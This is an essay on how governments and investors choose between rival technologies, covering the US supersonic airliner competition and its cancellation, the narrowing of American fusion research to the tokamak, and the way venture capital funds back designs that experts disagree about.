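The FAA asked for an airliner that could carry at least 125 to 160 passengers for 4,000 miles at Mach 2.2 or more. It set limits on the sonic boom and engine noise, and required the design to be "economically viable". Boeing, Lockheed and North American submitted designs in January 1964, which 210 government experts were to judge, according to Time magazine. None of the designs was acceptable, but the FAA kept Boeing and Lockheed in the competition and paid most of the cost of refining theirs.

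By 1966 both companies had proposed titanium aircraft about 300 feet long, carrying up to roughly 300 passengers at Mach 2.7 or more. The two designs differed mainly in the wing.

Boeing's wings swung on pivots, stretching almost straight out for take-off and landing and folding back into a narrow triangle for supersonic flight. In principle, this gave the aircraft a suitable wing for both low and high speeds. It could take off with less power and noise, and Boeing claimed that pilots would find it easier to master. But the whole load on each wing passed through one pivot, and the pivots, the machinery to turn them and the stronger structure around them all added weight.

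Lockheed proposed a fixed double-delta wing, with a small triangle running forward from a larger one. The forward part adds lift and helps keep the aircraft stable, so the design needed no horizontal tail. Lockheed argued that a wing without pivots would be simpler and lighter. Lockheed had also built titanium spy planes, while Boeing had never built a swing-wing aircraft. Boeing had designed one for the Air Force and Navy, but McNamara gave that contract to General Dynamics in 1962.

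Boeing made a stronger claim about cost than Lockheed. Airline Ratings' *The Supersonic Airliner That Turned Into A White Elephant* reports that Boeing won by promising to carry each seat a mile for less than the Boeing 707 did. Lockheed based its cost case mainly on a simple structure. Boeing's claim depended on how much weight the pivots of its swing wing would add, which nobody had measured in an airliner. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What About a Mach 3 Transport* reported that at the start of the 1960s some companies thought a swing wing would add only slightly to structural weight.

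The companies submitted their final designs in September 1966, and 235 evaluators from the FAA, NASA and the Defense Department compared them. They judged Lockheed's aircraft simpler to build and less risky, but expected Boeing's to be quieter and to perform somewhat better, especially at take-off. Boeing won, mainly because of its swing wing and managerial expertise, according to Bugos. General Electric won the engine contract because its engine suited Boeing's aircraft better than Pratt & Whitney's did. The FAA announced the winners on 31 December 1966.

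Nobody had flown either design. Mike Monroney, who chaired the Senate's aviation subcommittee, had wanted the government to pay for a prototype of each and choose after flight tests, according to Time's *Aviation*. Some FAA officials also discussed building two. But the Vietnam War and the aircraft were both getting more expensive, and the agency decided that one prototype was enough. The government therefore funded the rival designs in parallel only through design work, mock-ups and engine tests.

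Invention & Technology reports that Boeing's weight estimate rose from 500,000 pounds in 1966 to 675,000 in 1967, and that rumours put the eventual figure at 800,000 or more. Lockheed's final design came to about 590,000. Boeing's 175,000-pound increase was nearly three times the weight of its 300 passengers and their bags, which was about 60,000 pounds.

The aircraft's weight kept growing because each fix caused another problem. Boeing added small forward wings, stiffer structure and more hydraulic machinery. The extra weight shortened the range until the aircraft could no longer cross the Atlantic. Engineers moved the wing pivots to make room for more fuel, but this worsened the aircraft's climb. Improving the climb required larger engines or wings, which added more weight.

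In the spring of 1968 Boeing stopped work just before it was due to cut metal. That October it replaced the swing wing with a fixed one based on a NASA design. Reporters thought the new wing looked much like the losing double delta. According to Bugos, the new version's sonic boom was about 40% stronger, and it needed longer runways because it took off and landed faster.

### The better design or the bolder claim?

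The evaluators seem to have rewarded the bolder claim. They compared how each aircraft would perform if it worked as promised, and a working swing wing would have been better, though they knew it was the riskier choice. The advantage disappeared when Boeing tried to turn the design into an aircraft, and Lockheed's argument about weight proved right.

The evaluators had sensible reasons to prefer Boeing, though. It had built the most successful jet airliners, and airlines trusted it. Engine noise was a real problem at airports, and a swing wing might have reduced it. Lockheed's design never went through the detailed engineering that exposed Boeing's faults, and its weight would probably have grown too. Choosing Lockheed might have saved two years, but it probably would not have produced a profitable airliner, since Boeing's fixed-wing aircraft was still too expensive.

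A fly-off would have been expensive, since Boeing's two prototypes alone were to cost $1.44 billion. It might also have been unnecessary, because Boeing discovered through further design work, without building anything, that the swing wing would not work. If the FAA had paid both companies for another year or two of detailed design, it could have learned the same thing while Lockheed was still in the competition. Klein, at RAND, had advised delaying the choice until early development showed which designs were poor, but the FAA chose Boeing shortly before that information arrived.

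### How many aircraft would airlines buy?

The number sold mattered as much as the cost of each aircraft, because the government hoped to recover its money through royalties. An FAA official told Congress that this would take 300 sales. In 1967 the FAA forecast sales of about 500 by 1990 if the aircraft could fly supersonically only over water, and more than twice as many if it could do so over land. Douglas Aircraft published a study projecting a market for hundreds of Mach 3 airliners, but did not enter the competition, saying that its assembly lines were too busy.

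Outside economists were much less hopeful. The Stanford Research Institute found the project's economics very questionable in 1963, before the competition began. By 1970, Milton Friedman, Paul Samuelson, Kenneth Arrow and 13 other well-known economists, who rarely agreed with one another, had expressed reservations about the project.

The gap came largely from assumptions about fares and time. Suppose an ordinary flight across the Atlantic takes seven hours and a supersonic one takes three. A passenger will pay extra only if the four hours saved are worth more to them than the surcharge.

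| Surcharge | Price of each hour saved | Yearly pay needed if passengers value time at full pay | Yearly pay needed at half pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | Any | Any |
| 25% | $12.50 | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| 50% | $25 | $50,000 | $100,000 |

If supersonic seats cost no more than ordinary ones, nearly everyone would choose them, and airlines would need hundreds of aircraft. The median American family earned about $10,000 in 1970, so with a surcharge of 50% the market would consist of the rich and of business travellers whose employers paid. The fare depended on the cost per seat-mile, which rose with the aircraft's weight, and Boeing had underestimated that weight. If extra weight cut the number of seats from 300 to 200, the cost per seat would rise by half.

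Boeing had also compared its aircraft with the 707, but airlines would have to compare it with the 747, which was designed to cut the cost per seat-mile by about 30%. By the end of the decade, the supersonic aircraft was expected to cost twice as much as a 747 and carry two-thirds as many passengers, so each seat would cost three times as much. It would cruise about three times as fast, but time spent climbing, landing and waiting at airports would reduce that advantage. Because it would also burn far more fuel, Six's 1959 argument about productivity no longer held.

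The other large assumption was supersonic flight over land. By 1971, there was a tacit understanding that the aircraft would fly supersonically only over the oceans, according to *The Supersonic Transport* (Chatham and Huddle, 1971), a study for Congress. The study also suggested that, because of competition from Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144, the choice might be less about whether the world would have such aircraft than about who would build them. That overestimated the rivals, since the Soviet airline withdrew the Tu-144 after a short and troubled career.

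Airlines' deposits are a better guide to demand than the forecasts. From November 1963 airlines could reserve a place in the delivery queue for $200,000, refundable if the programme ended, and they reserved 112. In June 1967 the price rose to $750,000, and Boeing could spend the money on development, so airlines might lose it. They reserved only ten more places, though some of the drop was because later places were worth less. American airlines also agreed to risk $1 million for each place they already held, and nine of them paid $51 million in total. That was under 3% of the price of the aircraft. When Congress ended the programme, the airlines asked for the money back, and Congress returned it although the airlines' contracts ruled out a refund.

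### Sonic booms, airport noise and ozone

The 1963 memorandum already named the sonic boom as a major risk. That year the FAA limited the extra air pressure from the boom to 2 pounds per square foot during acceleration and 1.5 during cruise. The FAA treated the boom as a matter of design and public patience. It did not count the boom as a cost, although the people under the flight path would hear it and only the passengers would save time.

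In early tests over St Louis, sonic booms had interfered with daily life for about 90% of the people interviewed and annoyed 35%. In 1964 the FAA and the Air Force ran a larger test over Oklahoma City. Military aircraft made more than 1,200 booms between February and July, usually eight a day, and most were weaker than the limits for the airliner. The booms broke windows and drew about 15,000 complaints. At the beginning about 90% of residents said they could learn to live with the booms, but by the end 27% said they could not accept eight a day.

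Nearly three-quarters of Oklahoma City's residents were willing to put up with the sonic booms, a result supporters could cite. But the city was a friendly place for the test, because the FAA was a large employer there, and the booms stopped after six months.

The result looks worse when applied to a whole country. A boom spreads over a strip about a mile wide for every thousand feet of altitude, so an aircraft crossing the United States at 60,000 feet would expose a strip about 60 miles wide, home to roughly ten million people. If each of them would pay one cent to avoid the boom, one flight would do $100,000 of harm, or about $333 for each of 300 passengers. No forecast of ticket sales included such a cost.

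People outside the programme made the aircraft a public issue. The physicist William Shurcliff founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967, and his book on the subject sold more than 150,000 copies. The Sierra Club, the Wilderness Society and Friends of the Earth, founded in 1969, also joined the coalition against the aircraft, which had 31 organisations by the end. These groups had no part in the FAA's design competition, which ended before most of them took an interest.

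Airport noise became a separate problem in 1968, when Congress told the FAA to control it. Supersonic aircraft were exempt at first. In late 1969 the Department of Transportation told Boeing to meet a noise limit 12 decibels lower than the previous one. Meeting it required a heavier engine and wing on an aircraft that was already too heavy. Boeing replied that it no longer planned to put the aircraft into production, and that the government would have to pay for any further changes.

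Concern about ozone came last. Supersonic aircraft fly in the stratosphere, where exhaust can stay for years because the air mixes slowly. Critics first worried that water vapour would change the climate or thin the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light, causing more skin cancer. In 1971 Harold Johnston, a chemist at Berkeley, calculated that nitrogen oxides from a fleet of 500 aircraft might destroy about half of the ozone. Later work generally found smaller losses. But nobody in 1971 could rule out a large effect, and Congress paid for a three-year study, which reported after the programme had ended.

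### The vote in Congress

Congress supported the aircraft for a decade before ending its funding in 1971. The House narrowly approved funding in May 1970, but the Senate voted to end it that December, and a compromise extended it until March 1971. Both chambers then voted to stop, the Senate by 51 to 46. The House tried to revive the programme in May. William Allen, Boeing's chairman, told senators that restarting would take new contracts and another $500 million to $1 billion, and several who had been wavering gave up on the revival. The Senate rejected it by 58 to 37.

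Bell sent questionnaires to nearly 400 members of Congress, concentrating on those who had changed sides, and concluded that neither the economic nor the environmental opposition could have won alone. Invention & Technology points out that the last debates were almost entirely about whether the aircraft made economic sense. The two accounts are compatible, since environmental groups made the programme a national issue in an election year, and its cost gave members who did not care about sonic booms a reason to vote against it. Politicians' explanations of their own votes are not very reliable evidence, so it is uncertain how much each argument mattered.

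The government, the companies and the airlines had spent about $1 billion on the American programme. Concorde cost two to three times as much to develop. Congress could stop the American programme because it had to approve the money every year, a power that a treaty would have taken away. But neither the FAA nor Boeing stopped it, even though Boeing had lost interest in production well before Congress voted.

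### The case for the aircraft

Defenders of the American programme reasonably objected to the timing of its cancellation. Boeing had abandoned the swing wing and was about to build fixed-wing prototypes, and nobody would know how the new design performed until one flew. Estimates of the cost of finishing the prototypes ranged from $200 million to $1 billion, and President Richard Nixon argued that stopping would cost more than carrying on. Stopping did mean paying $97.3 million in termination costs, and about 13,000 people lost their jobs during an aerospace slump that, according to *The Space Shuttle Decision*, hit commercial aircraft makers hardest.

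Building prototypes would have resolved some questions about weight, range and noise, but it would not have settled whether airlines could make money, which was the Senate's main doubt.

Concorde's defenders add that the aircraft delivered the technical performance its designers promised, crossing the Atlantic at Mach 2 for decades. France also wanted the project to develop its materials, machining and electronics industries, which it did. British Airways eventually ran Concorde at an operating profit, after raising fares and dropping nearly every route except London to New York. That profit excludes the development cost and most of the purchase price.

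The most interesting defence is that regulation removed the market. In *Make America Boom Again*, Dourado and Hammond (2016) blame the 1973 American ban on supersonic flight over land, which gives designers no reward for a softer boom. They want to replace it with a noise standard so that makers can try to build quieter aircraft. The FAA's own forecast implied that the restriction cut the market by more than half. Boom Supersonic, a private company founded in 2014, is developing a new airliner.

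But the ban does not fully explain Concorde's commercial failure. American airlines decided to drop Concorde before the ban took effect, and it lost money on most of its routes over water, where the boom did not matter. Halaby, who had done more than anyone to persuade Kennedy, said a few years after the vote that an American aircraft "would have been a financial disaster for all concerned".

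## Fusion, 1970 to 2009: the money narrows to one design

After the laser measurement in Moscow, American spending on magnetic fusion grew from $34 million in 1970 to $355 million in 1979, helped by the oil embargo of 1973. Each generation of machines cost far more than the last, and by 1995 tokamaks received nearly nine-tenths of the money. The budget could have supported several designs if the machines had stayed small.

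### The Princeton test reactor, 1974

Robert Hirsch, who ran the AEC's fusion programme, wanted a tokamak that burned real fuel, deuterium and tritium. Earlier plans had called for deuterium alone, because tritium is radioactive and burning it makes the machine radioactive too. *Starpower* (1987), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology, lists Hirsch's reasons. He thought tritium would force physicists to treat fusion as an energy source instead of a branch of physics, and would show the public real fusion power before the government committed itself to the breeder, a fission reactor that makes its own fuel.

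Oak Ridge began designing a very large tokamak to reach breakeven, the point at which fusion reactions release as much power as the heating puts into the plasma. Breakeven required the density times the confinement time to reach about 100 trillion, in the units the AEC had used in 1966. The best experiments had reached 1 trillion, at about a third of the necessary temperature. Physics Today's *Scientists in the House* (1974) reported that several leading physicists, including the heads of fusion research at Princeton and Livermore, thought the step was too large.

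In January 1974 Hirsch asked Oak Ridge, and a team from Princeton and the manufacturer Westinghouse, to design a machine that would fire a beam of fast deuterium atoms into a tritium plasma. Three Princeton physicists had suggested this easier method. The fast particles fuse with the tritium while slowing down, so the machine could break even at 10 trillion instead of 100 trillion.

The two machines were expected to cost about the same. Oak Ridge proposed a larger ring with superconducting magnets, which use very little power, and hoped to get half the fusion from the beam and half from the rest of the plasma. Princeton proposed water-cooled copper magnets and a machine that could break even on fusion from the beam alone. Princeton's proposal therefore depended on fewer untested things.

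In July a committee recommended building the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR), and Hirsch's division gave it to Princeton. The committee consisted of Hirsch, three deputies and the fusion directors of the four big laboratories, two of which were competing to build the reactor. But sceptics from outside those laboratories also supported the decision. The reactor was expected to cost about $200 million, including inflation, and to be completed in 1980.

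Harold Furth of Princeton expected about 12 megawatts of fusion power from 10 megawatts of beam heating. This comparison left out the several hundred megawatts needed for the magnets, so "breakeven" was a goal for physicists, still far from a working power station.

By 1978 the official cost was $239 million and completion had slipped to March 1982. GAO's *Status of the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor Project* (1978) found that the Department of Energy (DOE), which had taken over the programme, was reporting only the part paid from its construction budget. Another $148.6 million came from operating funds, for a total of $387.6 million.

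TFTR made its first plasma in December 1982, but DOE put off the tritium experiments to save money, and they did not begin until 1993. The best result was 10.7 megawatts of fusion power, close to Furth's figure. Producing that took about 40 megawatts of heating instead of 10, so TFTR reached just over a quarter of breakeven.

### A plan for a power station by 2000

In 1976 the Energy Research and Development Administration, which ran the fusion program after the AEC and before DOE, published a plan to put fusion electricity on the grid by 2000. The plan depended on building a series of test reactors on time. Congress adopted it in the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980, which called for a twenty-year, $20 billion effort (Dean 2004, *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*). DOE officials had already told auditors that reaching a competitive design would cost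 about $18 billion (GAO 1979).

Twenty billion dollars over twenty years averages $1 billion a year, but actual budgets from 1977 to 1986 totaled about $3.9 billion, or $390 million a year. The Act set out a gradual increase but did not provide the money. The table compares the Act's targets, from GAO's *Status of DOE's Implementation of the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1983), with the budgets in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Data for Figures*.

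| Budget year | Target in the 1980 Act | Actual budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | $394 million (starting point) | $394 million |
| 1982 | $493 million | $451 million |
| 1983 | $616 million | $461 million |
| 1988 | $788 million | $346 million (requested) |

Inflation widened the gap in real terms. President Ronald Reagan's administration cut energy research in 1981, but it cut fusion less than solar power or conservation because private investors were unlikely to fund research so far from commercial use. DOE dropped the large engineering machine that the Act called for by 1990 and the demonstration power station that was to follow.

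The missing money certainly made the schedule impossible, and fusion's supporters often cite this history to explain why there is no fusion power station. But the schedule was a cost estimate made before anyone had run a machine of TFTR's size. TFTR needed four times the heating Furth had forecast, so even with full funding the later machines might not have worked as planned.

### Livermore's bet on mirrors

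In the mid-1970s most of the programme's leaders thought it could afford only one more machine of TFTR's size. DOE's predecessor chose Livermore's magnetic mirror over Los Alamos's pulsed pinch, and in 1976 approved the Mirror Fusion Test Facility. Edwin Kintner, a senior fusion official, later said he had wanted "these tokamak guys to have to look over their shoulders", according to Beautiful Public Data's *The Mirror Fusion Test Facility*.

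Livermore developed the tandem mirror to slow the leak at the ends. It has a smaller mirror at each end of a long central tube, and the plasma in these end mirrors builds up a voltage that pushes escaping ions back towards the middle. A small experiment, TMX, showed that this worked, but the Office of Technology Assessment reports that the gain was too small to justify changing the big machine.

Livermore then proposed an improvement called a thermal barrier, which would keep the electrons in the end mirrors hotter than those in the middle and so raise the voltage with less power. In 1979, before testing the barrier, Livermore asked to build it into the big machine and more than triple the machine's size. It planned to test the barrier on an upgraded TMX during construction, in time for engineers to make changes. Construction of the new version, MFTF-B, began in 1981.

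An outside review in 1978 advised DOE not to build a successor to TFTR until other designs had reached a similar stage and there was a convincing case that a tokamak could be an attractive power station. DOE planned to choose between the tokamak and the mirror after 1988 and then build a single engineering test reactor. For a while DOE's budgets followed this plan by funding both designs, with about $273 million for mirrors and $460 million for tokamaks from 1981 to 1983. Even so, a former head of the programme judged in early 1982 that mirrors were at least three years behind.

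In *Options to Upgrade the Mirror Fusion Test Facility*, which Livermore published in April 1983, Thomassen and Doggett expected MFTF-B to hold plasma for close to a second and to confirm the physics of a mirror reactor by 1987 or 1988. They calculated that if the machine had burned tritium, its fusion power would have been 62% of the power lost from the central tube but only 23% of the power lost from the whole machine. So MFTF-B would at best have roughly matched what TFTR eventually did. Its main attraction was its shape, because a reactor made of many identical sections in a straight line would be easier to build and repair than a ring.

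### Finished and mothballed

On 21 February 1986 about 300 people celebrated the completion of MFTF-B at Livermore. DOE put it into storage within a day, before anyone had made a plasma in it. John Herrington, the Secretary of Energy, wrote to the laboratory that "the budget pressures dictate that we must put it into standby". The fusion budget had fallen from $430 million to $362 million in a year, and DOE said it could not run both MFTF-B and TFTR. Putting MFTF-B into storage also saved the cost of getting it ready for experiments. *Mirror Fusion Test Facility (MFTF-B)*, a 1985 Livermore status paper, had given 1988 as their starting date.

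Accounts of MFTF-B's cost differ. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gives $372 million, and The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989) gives $246 million. The smaller figure probably leaves out operating funds. GAO found that the construction budget for TFTR covered 62% of its full cost, and $246 million is 66% of $372 million. The similar percentages suggest this explanation but don't prove it.

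People who worked in fusion still disagree about why the mirror lost. DOE told Congress in 1988 that it was ending the mirror programme for budgetary, not technical, reasons. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Fusion Energy Program* (1995) also judged the budget decisive, but noted that smaller mirror experiments had missed their targets. Charles Armentrout, a physicist who worked on tokamaks at the time, writes in Last Tech Age's *The MFTF-B story* that a competition over performance "never happened". William Labiak, who worked on MFTF-B from 1977 to 1986, replied there that the upgraded TMX had tested the thermal barrier and the plasma leaked out too fast. He thought this made MFTF-B a target. Both men were recalling events from decades earlier, but Labiak's account counts against the design he worked on.

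Labiak thought the design could produce at most five times as much fusion power as the heating put in. If so, a power station would have had little electricity to sell. Suppose a reactor uses 20 megawatts of heating to get 100 megawatts of fusion, turns 40% of the total heat into electricity, and loses half the electricity it feeds to the heating system. It generates 48 megawatts and uses 40 of them for heating, which leaves 8 for everything else, including the magnets. Livermore's reactor design assumed a ratio of about 26, at which the same 20 megawatts of heating would leave about 176 megawatts. The economics of a mirror power station therefore depended heavily on the end mirrors, which Livermore had built at full size before testing.

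MFTF-B was not the only large DOE project that was never used as planned. GAO's *Opportunity to Improve Management of Major System Acquisitions* (1996) counted 80 large DOE projects since 1980. DOE had completed 15, three of which it had not used for their intended purpose, and had ended another 31 after spending more than $10 billion on them. Engineers did use $11 million worth of Livermore's magnets to test superconductors for a tokamak.

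### The warning and the next cuts

In November 1986 a panel of DOE's Energy Research Advisory Board called the decision on MFTF-B difficult but necessary. It endorsed the programme and recommended extra money for a new machine, the Compact Ignition Tokamak, to study plasma that kept itself hot. The machine was meant for Princeton, which panel member Melvin Gottlieb had represented on the 1974 committee.

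The full Energy Research Advisory Board was more cautious. Its covering letter, published with the *Report of the Technical Panel on Magnetic Fusion* (1986), warned that an international reactor based on the tokamak could cause "premature focusing" on that design. The board wanted engineers from industry to compare possible reactors before any government agreed to build one.

DOE kept cutting the smaller designs to protect the large tokamaks. Oak Ridge finished a stellarator in 1987 but never had enough money to use it fully. In 1990 DOE cancelled a $75 million reversed-field pinch, a ring-shaped relative of ZETA, when it was three-quarters built. A $14 million machine called LSX, which held plasma in a compact ring inside a straight tube, passed its first tests that year and then ran out of funds. DOE also dropped the Compact Ignition Tokamak, whose estimated cost rose from $360 million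 in 1986 to almost $1 billion, and cancelled its successor in 1991.

DOE tried once to set up a new contest. In 1989 it proposed to cut magnetic fusion by $50 million so that inertial fusion, which crushes a fuel pellet with lasers or particle beams, could catch up. Critics pointed out that DOE would be comparing two machines built to answer narrow questions in physics, and that neither could show which approach would make the better power station. A review committee concluded in 1990 that it was too early to choose and that DOE should pay for both. Congress and DOE did not provide the extra money the committee recommended.

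### The 1995 budget and ITER

For 1995 DOE requested $373 million for fusion energy, which it planned to divide as follows.

| Use | Share |
|---|---|
| ITER, an international tokamak | 41% |
| Tokamak Physics Experiment (TPX), planned for Princeton | 33% |
| Running TFTR | 14% |
| Everything else | 12% |

The roughly $45 million in the last row covered materials, reactor technology and every rival design. Spending was slightly less concentrated than the figures suggest, because more than half of ITER's share went to supporting research and not directly to its design. The government also spent $176 million on inertial fusion through its weapons programme.

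TPX would have cost about $700 million. The Office of Technology Assessment found that it would provide no advance that ITER both needed and could not get elsewhere. One of its purposes was to keep the American programme strong after TFTR closed. That is a reasonable aim for a laboratory with skilled staff, but it is a reason to build another tokamak whether or not the tokamak is the best design.

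ITER came out of the 1985 summit between Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. The United States, the Soviet Union, Europe and Japan agreed to design a tokamak that could produce 1,000 megawatts of fusion heat, but no electricity. Early estimates put the construction cost at $6.9 billion in 1993 prices, and some analysts expected $8 billion to $10 billion. If the United States had paid a quarter of $10 billion over eight years, ITER would have taken more than 80% of the American fusion budget each year.

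Congress did not accept that and cut the fusion budget from $365 million in 1995 to $244 million in 1996 and $225 million in 1997. It told DOE to concentrate on science instead of a timetable for power stations. TPX was never built, TFTR closed in 1997, and the United States left ITER in 1998. The other partners redesigned ITER to cost about half as much. The United States rejoined in 2003, and in 2006 seven partners signed an agreement to build it in France for about €5 billion. By 2010 the expected cost of the European Union's share, a little under half the total, had risen from €2.7 billion to €7.2 billion.

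### Did the tokamak win, or did its rivals starve?

The argument that the tokamak won on merit starts with its results. By 1986 the TFTR tokamak had reached 10,000 times the density and confinement of the 1950s machines, and about 200 times their temperature. No other magnetic design came close. In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment thought the evidence justified a large experiment for only one other magnetic design, the stellarator.

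The opposing argument is that the rival designs had weak evidence because nobody paid to collect it. The same study found that experiments on existing reversed-field machines could restart for less than $5 million, about 1% of the budget. A theoretical comparison of many designs would have cost even less. Even DOE complained in its 1993 budget request that lack of money had made it narrow the programme "prematurely".

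One way to separate the two explanations is to compare designs at the same size, such as a small pinch with the small tokamaks of 1970 rather than with TFTR. If the pinch held its plasma about as well, the later gap probably came from the difference in funding. If it did much worse, the programme had good reason to drop it. For mirrors, the most useful evidence would be the detailed results of the upgraded TMX, which might show whether the barrier failed for a reason that would also affect a larger machine. If so, the programme lost little by mothballing MFTF-B. Running MFTF-B and comparing its results with Livermore's 1983 forecasts would have come closer to a decisive test.

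Europe and Japan offer a rough comparison with the United States. Their budgets were steadier in the 1980s, and both built large tokamaks first, so American budget cuts cannot explain the tokamak's lead. But a country could put the tokamak first without abandoning other designs. Japan also spent about $1 billion on a large stellarator, and Germany planned one of similar size.

The American cuts of 1996 also show that a small budget does not fully explain the earlier narrowing. Although the fusion program had a third less money, DOE's advisers recommended more work on alternative designs, and those designs made a modest recovery. DOE had earlier committed to machines so large that they absorbed whatever Congress provided. Stopping one of them meant closing a major laboratory's main project, so it was much easier to stop a $14 million experiment. This is lock-in, but it does not show that any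 rival design was better.

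## Venture capital and disputed technology, 1977 to 2020

The US government had to defend its fusion machines and supersonic airliner to Congress. A venture fund answers to far fewer people, and it can make money by backing designs that most experts expect to fail.

### How a venture fund makes its money

Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan (2016), in *Venture Capital and Cleantech*, describe the typical fund as a ten-year partnership. Outside investors, such as pension funds and university endowments, supply the money. The managers invest it in ten to twenty young companies over the first five years and spend the last five selling the fund's shares, either to a larger firm that buys the company or through a stock exchange listing. They usually charge about 2% of the fund a year and keep a fifth of the profits. Because they share in the gains but not the losses, they have a reason of their own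 to prefer risky investments.

*Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) cites estimates that about half of venture-backed companies end up worth nothing, and that a tenth of investments bring in 85% of the returns. Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of twenty companies. Twelve return nothing, six return the $5 million, one returns five times the money and one returns fifty times. The fund turns $100 million into $305 million, and $250 million of that comes from one company. Without that company, the fund would have lost almost half its money.

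The fund would still have been right to invest, even though an expert would correctly have given each of the twenty investments a 5% chance of a huge success.

Professional investors do not reliably recognise the winners. Sequoia Capital invested $12.5 million in Google in 1999, when other search engines already dominated the market, and Sequoia's stake was worth $4 billion when the firm sold it in 2005. A partner at Bessemer Ventures, whose friend had rented her garage to Google's founders, avoided meeting them. Bessemer also turned down Intel, Apple and FedEx.

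### Paying for one test at a time

Funds limit their losses by investing in stages. A company's first "seed" round is typically $1 million or less, the next few are around $10 million each, and late rounds can reach $100 million or more. A fund usually gives up on a company that cannot find a buyer or a stock-market listing within three to five years of a large round.

*Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) gives the example of a start-up that needs $4 million for a first test, which it has a 20% chance of passing. If it passes, it needs another $10 million and has a 40% chance of being worth $100 million. Otherwise it is worth nothing. An investor who had to commit all $14 million at the start would have an 8% chance of getting $100 million, and would lose $6 million on average. An investor who can stop after a failed test spends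 $6 million on average for an expected return of $8 million, and so gains $2 million on average.

In this example, a company that has passed its test is worth $30 million before the second investment, which is 40% of $100 million minus the $10 million it still needs. The test is worth paying for if it costs less than $30 million multiplied by the chance of passing.

| Cost of the first test | Lowest chance of passing that justifies it |
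|---|---|
| $2 million | 7% |
| $4 million | 13% |
| $15 million | 50% |
| $25 million | 83% |

A fund can sensibly back a design with a one-in-ten chance of success if the test costs $2 million. If the test costs $25 million, the fund has to be fairly sure beforehand, so it will seldom back a design that experts disagree about.

### The most optimistic investors set the price

The economist Edward Miller argued in 1977 that disagreement about a company can raise its share price. Bart and Masse (1981) explained in *Divergence of Opinion and Risk* that a share's price reflects only the expectations of the optimistic minority who trade it.

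Suppose ten investors value a start-up at $0, $10 million, $20 million and so on up to $90 million, an average of $45 million. The start-up needs money from only two of them, so it can make a deal at a price near $80 million with the two who value it at $80 million and $90 million. The other eight stay out, and their doubts have no effect. If the ten disagreed less, with valuations running from $36 million to $54 million in steps of $2 million, the average would still be $45 million but the price would be about $52 million.

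Doubters can lower the price if they have a way to bet against the company. On a stock exchange they can sell short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, at a profit if the price has fallen. Suppose each doubter in the first example could sell short one stake, the same size as each of the two the founder is selling. At a price of $40 million, four investors would sell short and six would buy. With the founder's two stakes, there would be six for sale and six buyers, so the price would settle there, at about half what it was. But it is hard to sell short a private start-up, because there are hardly any shares to borrow.

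The example shows roughly the most that disagreement can raise a price, because an investor who values the company at $90 million can guess that others have turned it down, and a careful one would ask why and offer less. Tests of Miller's idea on listed shares have given conflicting results.

Optimists also need investors who will trust them with money. Allen and Gale's *Diversity of Opinion and Financing of New Technologies* compares managers who invest for others with markets in which each investor studies the technology and decides alone. A manager saves investors the expense of studying the technology, but those who expect to disagree with the manager may not invest. Markets tend to do better when opinions differ widely and information costs little. A venture fund avoids part of the problem because its investors commit their money before they know which designs the managers will choose.

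Miller's effect also gives the founder of a weak company a reason to keep investors disagreeing. *Entrepreneurial Experimentation Design for Venture Finance* (Gans, 2025) models founders who choose which tests to show investors. A founder with a strong project gains from a precise test, which brings investors' opinions together near the truth. A founder with a weak project gains more from a small test that measures many things, because at least one investor may interpret the results favourably. The paper presents no data, but if its theory is right, private companies with weak designs will avoid decisive tests. The Soviet tokamak team, which was confident of its result, had invited a decisive test.

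Disagreement can be a good sign, though. Gius (2025), in *Disagreement Predicts Startup Success*, studied 2,650 start-ups in 67 venture competitions. Those that divided the judges most later raised more money, earned more revenue and were more often acquired or listed on a stock exchange, especially if their ideas were unusual. Under Miller's argument, they would raise more money even if disagreement revealed nothing about quality. Their higher revenue is better evidence of quality because judges' scores don't influence customers, although a company with more money can also sell more.

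### Letting one partner decide

Some venture firms use voting rules that favor optimists. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020), in *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation*, asked 55 of the largest American firms how their partners vote, and 35 answered. For seed investments, 60% let a single enthusiastic partner go ahead whatever the others thought, and another 30% did so unless someone vetoed it. At the next stage only 20% left the decision to one partner, and for mature companies the share was lower still. Most of these firms invest at every stage, so the same partners were changing the rule as companies grew.

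Firms said they did this to "catch outliers", according to Malenko, Nanda and colleagues in the version of *Catching outliers* that the *Journal of Finance* accepted in 2024. Suppose five partners each judge a different aspect of a company, such as its technology, team or market, and vote yes if they score it 6 or more out of 10. One company scores 10 for technology and 4 for everything else, while another scores 6 throughout. A majority vote would fund only the second. Malenko and colleagues argue that when a few companies earn most of the returns, a huge success is more likely to have one exceptional strength than five good ones, so majority voting tends to reject the companies that would earn the most.

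In the model's numerical example, a fund with five partners makes 25 investments. Its chance of at least one that returns ten times the money invested is 55.7% if one partner can decide, 20.2% with majority voting and 15% if the partners must be unanimous. These figures are calculated from the model's assumptions, not from any fund's results. The advantage of letting one partner decide disappears if partners push pet projects for their own benefit.

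Fitzgerald and Ray (2025), in *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions*, studied over 18,500 scores that judges at a large American venture firm gave to more than 7,000 applicants to its accelerator, a programme that invests in and trains very young companies. Companies chosen by consensus did better on average. Companies chosen by one judge who championed them had much more variable results and may have included more of the extreme successes. The sample covers only three years of applicants, and extreme successes are rare and slow to appear, so the finding about averages is more reliable than the one about extreme successes.

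Some of the champions' enthusiasm came from having a background in common with the founder. At the first stage, judges who shared a founder's gender, ethnicity or school scored the same applicant 8% to 11% higher than other judges did, and their scores predicted the company's performance less accurately. The bias mostly went away when judges interviewed founders together.

### What happens when money is plentiful

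The supply of venture money rises and falls, which affects how risky a design investors will accept. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf followed 12,285 American start-ups, first funded between 1985 and 2004, to the end of 2010. Start-ups first funded in a fairly busy quarter, when many others were too, had a 35% chance of going bankrupt, against 20% for those from a fairly quiet one. But among companies that reached the stock market, those from the busy quarter were worth about $54 million more on the day they listed, when the median company was worth $151 million. They also had more patents, and later patents cited theirs more often.

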